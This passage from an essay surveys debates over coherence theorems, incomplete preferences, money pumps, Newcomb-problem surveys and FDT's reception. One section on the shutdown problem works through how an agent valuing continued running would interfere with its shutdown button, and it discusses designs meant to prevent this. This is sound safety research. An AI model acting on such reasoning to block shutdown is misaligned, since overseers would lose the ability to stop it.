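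- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The theorem has nothing to do with losses or exploitation. Thornley goes through the other results that people cite:

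| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem, Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | agents that satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | no mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | agents accept bets that guarantee a loss if their credences break the rules of probability | about beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | about beliefs, not preferences |
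| Complete class theorem | a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | assumes completeness and transitivity |

The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise, but it applies only to agents that already have complete preferences. Schwarz complained that FDT lacked a representation theorem, but such a theorem would not have shown that agents who reject FDT lose out either.

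### The egg and the album

Completeness requires more of an agent than choosing one of two options when it has to. It also rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, which differ from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But if she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may be unable to rank them, even with a dollar added to the egg. Because completeness rules out such gaps, an agent that has even one of them does not maximise expected utility.

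The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank either against B.

1. She has A, and someone offers her B for it. She does not prefer A, so she may accept.
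2. She now has B, and someone offers her A-minus for it. She does not prefer B, so she may accept again.

She ends up with the egg and no dollar, though she could have kept both and knew about the two offers in advance.

Thornley points out that her preferences do not force her to make both trades. She can avoid the loss by following a rule against choosing any option worse than one she has already turned down. Since she turned down A at the first step, she must refuse A-minus at the second and keep the album. The rule does not require her to act against her preferences, because she did not prefer the bare egg to the album.

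Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. To make it act against its preferences, the rule would have to forbid B, because B is worse than A, and leave the agent with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. But an agent that foresaw that both remaining options were worse than A would not have turned A down.

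Gustafsson offers a stronger money pump, which he argues forces an agent with incomplete preferences to lose. It relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. At the second step above, the agent can no longer reach A, so the principle does not let her reject A-minus on the grounds that she once had something better. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI systems needs a different premise, that their choices will not in fact depend on options they have passed up. That premise is false for an agent that follows his rule.

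Supporters of updateless decision theory cannot easily insist on separability, since they already reject it. Demski's defence of taking the box with the bomb relies on branches of the game tree that the man can no longer reach. One commenter on Thornley's post noted that agents may need to bind their later choices to do well in Parfit's hitchhiker.

Thornley claims that his rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness, which seems too strong as worded. He criticises another rule, from John Wentworth's post *Why Subagents?*, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. Suppose an agent has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule, the agent refuses the first swap and misses the dollar. Thornley's rule also permits this refusal, because the agent has not yet turned anything down. To be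 sure of getting the dollar, the agent has to compare whole plans in advance and see that swapping twice is better than keeping the egg.

### The quarrel over the title

Many of the first replies were about the word "theorem". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the title was plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and bear on whether an agent is coherent. He compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions one can reject. Thornley answered that people could use the phrase "coherence theorem" as they liked, but that the theorem needed for the first premise does not exist.

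Habryka also found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Other commenters suggested a system that would need too many resources to compare every pair of options, one that copies incomplete human preferences, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Habryka later wrote that arguing against completeness was "a pretty good thing to do" and that the post made a decent contribution, though he still disliked the accusation that everyone had made a mistake.

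Yudkowsky said that the important question is whether an agent chooses dominated strategies, not whether it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He and Thornley discussed the example of a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. The objection was that if Thornley's agents escape exploitation only by lacking preferences, as a rock does, they reveal little about powerful agents that steer the future. Thornley replied that a rock can be treated as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete, whereas his agent could be as powerful as one liked and still have a preferential gap between options A and B. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do. Thornley restated the abstract case, and the two did not agree.

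One respondent tried to supply the missing theorem by describing how to take pennies from anyone with circular preferences through a cycle of trades. If the person could not rank two goods, the respondent would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle. The respondent claimed that adding the complete class theorem would then yield a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following his own rule would refuse some of those swaps. He added that the argument rules out only circular preferences, while transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot rank A against C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

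### What Thornley conceded

Another commenter then built a money pump for that last agent. Given a choice between A and C, the agent may take C, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another penny to swap B for A. It then has A but is two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the later offers would see that choosing C leads to A minus two cents, so it would choose A. But he also said he had become less convinced that one can assume advanced AI systems know their future trades. If they don't, he conceded, there may be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

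The commenter took the argument further by charging one cent for choosing A at the start. The agent still chooses A, because it would rather lose one cent than two. It therefore pays to avoid being offered more trades. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but denied that the agent had chosen a dominated strategy.

Thornley amended his rule in response to a case involving luck. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, and the toss pays nothing. Someone then offers it $9. Under the original rule, the agent must refuse because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. Thornley agreed that this was a mistake and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since turning the option down.

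Charlie Steiner worried more generally that an agent that remembers its choices and acts consistently with them will gradually come to look as if it had complete preferences. For example, once it has taken the egg over the album, it must also refuse a slightly damaged album, as if it preferred the egg to that album. Thornley called this a great point and said he was still working out his view. He later granted that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but he thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

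A related objection is that the theorems concern only behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether an agent has a gap internally. Thornley replied that one cannot predict an agent's behaviour without saying what its preferences are about. An agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is losing money for nothing if it cares about flavours. It may be getting what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades.

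The defenders' most durable reply conceded that an agent might have gaps in its preferences and still avoid exploitation. But they argued that agents that maximise expected utility are simple and natural, so anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent possible will probably end up with something close to one. Thornley said this "could well be right". He mainly wanted to reject the idea that a powerful agent with incomplete preferences will later complete them to avoid being exploited. He also accepted that, to avoid dominated strategies, an agent needs either complete preferences, or foresight and a rule like his.

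The commenter who built the second money pump proposed a weaker theorem. If an agent satisfies the other axioms but not completeness, perhaps one can describe its behaviour as picking a utility function at random before a game and maximising it throughout. The agent prefers A to B if every function it might pick ranks A higher, and has a preferential gap between them if the functions disagree. Thornley thought this roughly matched an already published theorem.

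### Later work on incomplete preferences

Some AI researchers soon stated the coherence argument more carefully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that coherence arguments are weaker than the AI alignment literature has often assumed. It credits Petersen (2023) with formalising the reply to Gustafsson, through a rule for choosing over time that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. It also cites Adam Bales, who had commented on a draft of Thornley's post and argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have disadvantages and brings limited benefits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) still uses the phrase "coherence theorems", but describes them as results that assume certain axioms and mentions incomplete preferences as a difficulty.

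Others continued to defend coherence, including Wentworth and David Lorell, whose *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024) was meant to clear up confusions about the subject. The theorem concerns a world where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent's values concern the state at some final time. A result for such a simple setting cannot establish the premise that Thornley attacked, which covers every agent that fails to maximise expected utility.

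Incomplete preferences also create problems when chance is involved. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

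Suppose a trader cannot rank a gain in apples against a loss in oranges. She is offered a coin toss that gives her three apples and takes one orange on heads, and gives her three oranges and takes one apple on tails. She prefers neither result to what she has now, but on average the toss gains her one apple and one orange. Philosophers and economists commonly represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions and value each gamble at its average. On this approach, she should accept the toss, which breaks Negative Dominance. This does not restore the money pump argument, since neither result is worse for her than what she had. But an agent with incomplete preferences must give up another attractive principle.

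### Agents that do not resist shutdown

In February 2024, Thornley published *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, which treats gaps in an agent's preferences as something designers might want. The shutdown problem is to build an agent that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown and otherwise pursues its goals well.

An agent with complete preferences has trouble meeting these conditions. Thornley argues that a useful agent must prefer some plan, A-plus, to another plan, A. If it is indifferent between A and being shut down, then by transitivity it prefers A-plus to being shut down, so it has a reason to block the button. If it is indifferent between A-plus and being shut down, it prefers shutdown to A, so it has a reason to press the button itself when A is the best it can do. An agent with a preferential gap between shutdown and both plans avoids this difficulty.

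Thornley had also proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. It concerns an agent that can press the shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it, where each choice changes the chance of shutdown. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that they do not depend on what other options are available, and that the agent plans by working backwards from later choices. An agent that satisfies all six acts on its preferences between the lotteries its choices lead to.

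Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 4. If leaving the shutdown button alone means a 50% chance of shutdown, that option has an expected value of 7. If interfering reduces the chance to 10%, the expected value rises to 9.4, so the agent interferes. An agent that values shutdown more than running will press the button. Many agents would probably expect to do more good by continuing to run, and so would favour preventing shutdown.

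A preferential gap helps only if it carries over to such lotteries. Suppose an agent cannot rank running against being shut down, and blocking the shutdown button would be a setback for it without making shutdown impossible. Blocking leads either to running with the setback or to shutdown, while leaving the button alone leads either to running without the setback or to shutdown. The agent prefers neither outcome of blocking to either outcome of leaving the button alone, so if it obeys Negative Dominance, it does not prefer to block. It might still block arbitrarily, since it may choose either of two options it cannot rank. A designer would therefore also have to make it prefer leaving the button alone. If its range of options is rich enough, the agent will have to violate independence.

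In 2023, Thornley argued that advanced agents could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the stronger claim that safe agents need incomplete preferences. It models a machine that tries to satisfy a human's preferences, with a shutdown instruction attached to each possible act. The machine can block the instruction or cause its own shutdown. Among other things, the proposal requires that the machine's preferences about acts and its preferences about shutdown not depend on each other. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, so the proposal gives up continuity as well as completeness.

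These proposals rely on Thornley's argument that a capable agent can avoid being exploited without filling the gaps in its preferences. They leave open whether training will produce agents with such gaps, and the defenders' weaker claim still applies to that question.

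## How far the exchanges changed academic decision theory and AI research

Most philosophers who write about decision theory never took part in these exchanges, so if the exchanges changed the field, the change should be visible in what those philosophers believe and publish.

### The surveys of 2009 and 2020

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2009 and 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. *Preliminary Survey results* gives the 2009 totals for faculty at 99 leading departments. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports the 2020 figures, which cover a wider range of departments. The percentages include people who only lean towards an answer.

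| Survey and group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all faculty surveyed | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2009, decision theory specialists | 31 | 26% | 61% |
| 2020, all philosophers surveyed | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| 2020, decision theory specialists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| 2020, departments comparable to those of 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| 2020, specialists in those departments | 22 | 23% | 73% |

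When Bourget and Chalmers counted both years in the same way for comparable departments, one-boxers went from 21.3% in 2009 to 20.1% in 2020, and two-boxers from 31.4% to 31.2%. Among people who answered both surveys, each side lost about one and a half points. The one-boxing figures for philosophers in general, 21% in 2009 and 31% in 2020, are not directly comparable, because the 2009 total includes people who skipped the question or did not know the problem and the 2020 total leaves them out.

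Any shift among specialists in comparable departments was towards choosing two boxes. In 2009, 19 of 31 chose two boxes, and in 2020, 16 of 22 did. That is a rise of about 11 points, but the groups are so small that the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, even if one treats the respondents as random samples.

Even if the shift was real, it would be hard to credit to the exchanges. Half the time between the surveys had passed before the Cambridge conference of 2015, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's article only five months before the second survey opened. The survey had no question about what had influenced respondents, and it covered only the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, in which EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box. A new one-boxer might therefore never have heard of FDT. A question about the transparent-box version, where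 the two theories disagree, would have been more revealing.

The AI decision theorists' audience had also formed its view of Newcomb's problem before these exchanges began. In a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, 61% chose one box and 7% chose two.

In the 2020 survey, 67% of the decision theorists in comparable departments accepted a psychological view of personal identity, against 44% of philosophers there. Some people think academics reject FDT because they identify with their bodies rather than their algorithms, but *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* concludes from these figures that either this explanation is wrong or these decision theorists have not followed their view through. However, only 18 of them answered, and the psychological view is mainly about what makes someone the same person over time, so one can accept it without thinking that a distant copy's choice is one's own.

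### FDT in reference works and journals

Paul Weirich revised the text and bibliography of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory in October 2024. Its opening contrasts causal dependence with "merely evidential" dependence and does not mention the logical dependence that functional decision theory adds. The omission is weak evidence of neglect, since any introduction to causal decision theory would start with that contrast.

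Journals provide clearer evidence. Levinstein and Soares's article *Cheating Death in Damascus* presented FDT to the readers of a leading journal, in slightly milder terms than they had first used. In the 2017 version, they wrote that CDT and EDT "both face fatal counterexamples", but the 2020 abstract omitted the word "fatal". A referee may have asked for the change, or Levinstein and Soares may have decided on it themselves.

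Greene's chapter on success-first theories cites a paper by Soares and Fallenstein as one source of the complaint that EDT agents end up poor. The citation documents an influence, but a small one, because Greene also cites the philosopher Frank Arntzenius for the same complaint.

Other philosophers reached similar questions independently. Jack Spencer's review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the volume that contains Greene's chapter, describes an essay by Chrisoula Andreou on whether it can be rational to choose an option that one knows for certain to be the worst available. MacAskill and FDT's defenders argued about this question in the Bomb case, but Andreou approaches it through a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, which would make you ill for a day. You don't have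 to drink it. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking can only make things worse. If you foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention. The puzzle closely resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, and philosophers were discussing it long before FDT existed.

The 2026 preprint *When to take one box, when to take two* calls FDT "an interesting alternative" to CDT and EDT but sides with CDT. It argues that a decision theory should work for problems without fantastic elements, and presents four cases that lead from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. In the first, the lesion affects people's desire to smoke, and nearly everyone agrees that smoking is the right choice. In the second, the lesion affects the rule people use to make decisions. The last is the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who smokes in the first case and takes one box in the last has to say where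 in the series CDT starts to go wrong.

*When to take one box, when to take two* suggests starting the debate with the case about decision rules, because it is simpler than the later ones. An EDT agent may already abstain from smoking in this case, if its choice is evidence about which rule it has. According to the paper, an FDT agent should smoke, because even if other people share its decision function, whether they smoke makes no difference to it. If that is right, FDT must disagree with CDT only later in the series, presumably where somebody predicts the agent by modelling its decision function. The series therefore helps to show where the theories disagree, but it does not settle which is right.

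The other preprint, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), compares decision theories by the expected utility of following them. It argues that ranking the theories this way requires further assumptions. One is that an agent's beliefs are correct wherever it relies on them to choose an act. Another is that the theory an agent follows affects its utility only through the act it chooses. Under these assumptions, CDT does better than EDT, and no theory does better than a third, which the paper calls PDT.

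The assumption about acts resembles the notion of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares struggled to define, since it rules out a predictor who pays people simply for following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also measure theories by performance, but Gauthier and Greene had also done so, and these resemblances don't show where the ideas came from. The result also shows that judging theories by performance need not favour EDT over CDT, despite the common argument that one-boxers end up richer.

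### An offer that costs CDT agents money

Some of the most substantial work connecting academic decision theory and AI research does not mention FDT in its main argument. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld, who had written for the *Synthese* special issue, and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describe a seller who can make money from CDT agents. Their argument resembles the one Soares mentioned to Carlsmith.

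A seller offers a buyer two boxes for $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no coin or other random device whose result she can't foresee.

A CDT agent reasons as follows:

1. The contents are already fixed. The seller predicted that he would buy at most one box, so at least one box contains $3.
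2. His probabilities that each box contains the money must therefore add up to at least 1, so for at least one box the probability is 0.5 or more.
3. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 and costs $1, so he should buy it.

But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses 25 cents. An EDT agent keeps its dollar, and so does an FDT agent, provided that the seller's prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

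Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He expects that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by turning down everything she offered.

The standard defence of two-boxing does not apply to these cases. A two-boxer can say that she never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had already left box B empty, whereas the buyer could have kept his money.

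Schwarz discusses the argument on his blog under the heading "More troublesome sequential choices", together with a 2021 paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. He presents both papers as suggesting that CDT gives problematic advice in certain sequences of decisions. In related posts he discusses what he calls two "great puzzles" by Ahmed, in which CDT appears to violate some attractive principles about choice over time. He also discusses a case in which some forms of CDT let an agent rationally choose a plan that it cannot rationally carry out.

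Schwarz assumes that supporters of CDT should accept ratifiability, the condition that an act is permissible only if it still looks best on the supposition that one will choose it. None of the buyer's options meets this condition. If he supposes that he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he supposes that he will buy neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better. Schwarz thinks that in such cases the agent should be undecided, in a stable state where no option looks better than staying undecided.

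The buyer is in such a state when he is equally inclined towards each box. Each box then has at least an even chance of containing the money, so both still look better than buying nothing. Ratifiability therefore explains why he cannot settle on a box, but does not imply that he should keep his dollar. Schwarz admits that some other problems lack even a stable state of indecision, and that he isn't sure what to say about them.

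The seller case also raises a problem for a principle that Schwarz calls Could-Have-Done-Better: one should not choose an act that one knows would leave one worse off than some identifiable alternative. He considers this the basis of the simplest argument for two-boxing. If the seller never makes a mistake, a buyer who knows which box he is about to buy also knows that it is empty and that he would do better to keep his dollar. A causal decision theorist can correctly reply that CDT stops recommending that box once the buyer knows he will take it, but CDT then recommends the other box and never recommends leaving.

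In this documented exchange, two computer scientists published an argument in a philosophy journal, and a causal decision theorist took it seriously. But philosophers already had such arguments. Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which Schwarz was working through in these posts, includes a case against CDT that uses bets on entangled particles and requires no predictor.

### Hedging between decision theories

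*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) brought together several people from the earlier exchanges. MacAskill and Shulman wrote it with Oesterheld, Aron Vallinder and Johannes Treutlein, who had spoken at the Munich workshop. They argue that an altruistic person who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct should often follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely.

The argument depends on how much is at stake according to each theory. Suppose that in a medical version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds medicine for one patient and the opaque box holds medicine for ten or for nobody, and that the predictor is perfect. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves one more patient. According to EDT, one-boxers save ten patients and two-boxers save one, so taking one box is better by nine. If the agent is 99% confident in CDT, she compares:

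- the advantage of two boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 patients
- the advantage of one box: 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 patients

She should take both boxes. But suppose there are 100 such agents, including her, who reason alike, each with her own boxes and patients. Under EDT, her choice is evidence about what all of them will do, so one-boxing is better by 900 patients, or 9 when multiplied by her 1% confidence in EDT. Under CDT, her choice still affects only her own boxes, so the weighted advantage of taking both stays at 0.99. She should now take one box, and would do so with as few as twelve such agents.

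The conclusion requires altruism, because a selfish agent would not care about other people's patients. It also requires a way to compare a patient saved according to CDT with one saved according to EDT. A person who is certain of CDT can ignore the argument. For an altruistic agent who is not certain, even a one in a billion chance that EDT is correct would determine what to do if there were enough similar agents, and some people will see this as a reason to distrust the method.

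Hedging between causal and evidential decision theory (EDT) was not a new idea, since Nozick had suggested giving weight to both in 1993. The role of distant agents who reason alike owes more to the AI side. Oesterheld explored it in a long 2017 paper about cooperation across a very large universe, and in 2021 it was central to "The Evidentialist's Wager" in the *Journal of Philosophy*. This is a clear case of an idea passing into the academic literature. But the idea supports EDT, and MacAskill could endorse the wager without withdrawing his criticisms of FDT.

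### MIRI after the critiques

After the critiques appeared, Demski and Bensinger both described FDT as a family of theories rather than a single precise one. The critics drew attention to this vagueness but did not cause it, since MIRI had already called FDT a broad category in its March 2017 announcement, before either Schwarz or MacAskill had published anything about it.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have changed the theory either, since his July 2026 account matches the one he and Soares gave in 2017. Demski did have doubts about updatelessness, but they came from problems in his own research.

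In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. The announcement came after the philosophers' criticisms, but MIRI's stated reason was unrelated to them.

The work is now more scattered. Wei Dai still discusses the foundations of UDT on LessWrong, where newer writers such as Schmied are trying to restate the whole approach. Conitzer set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies how artificial agents can cooperate, including those that can read or simulate one another's code. Philosophers still publish on Newcomb's problem in their own journals, but some, like Thornley, now apply decision theory directly to problems in AI safety.
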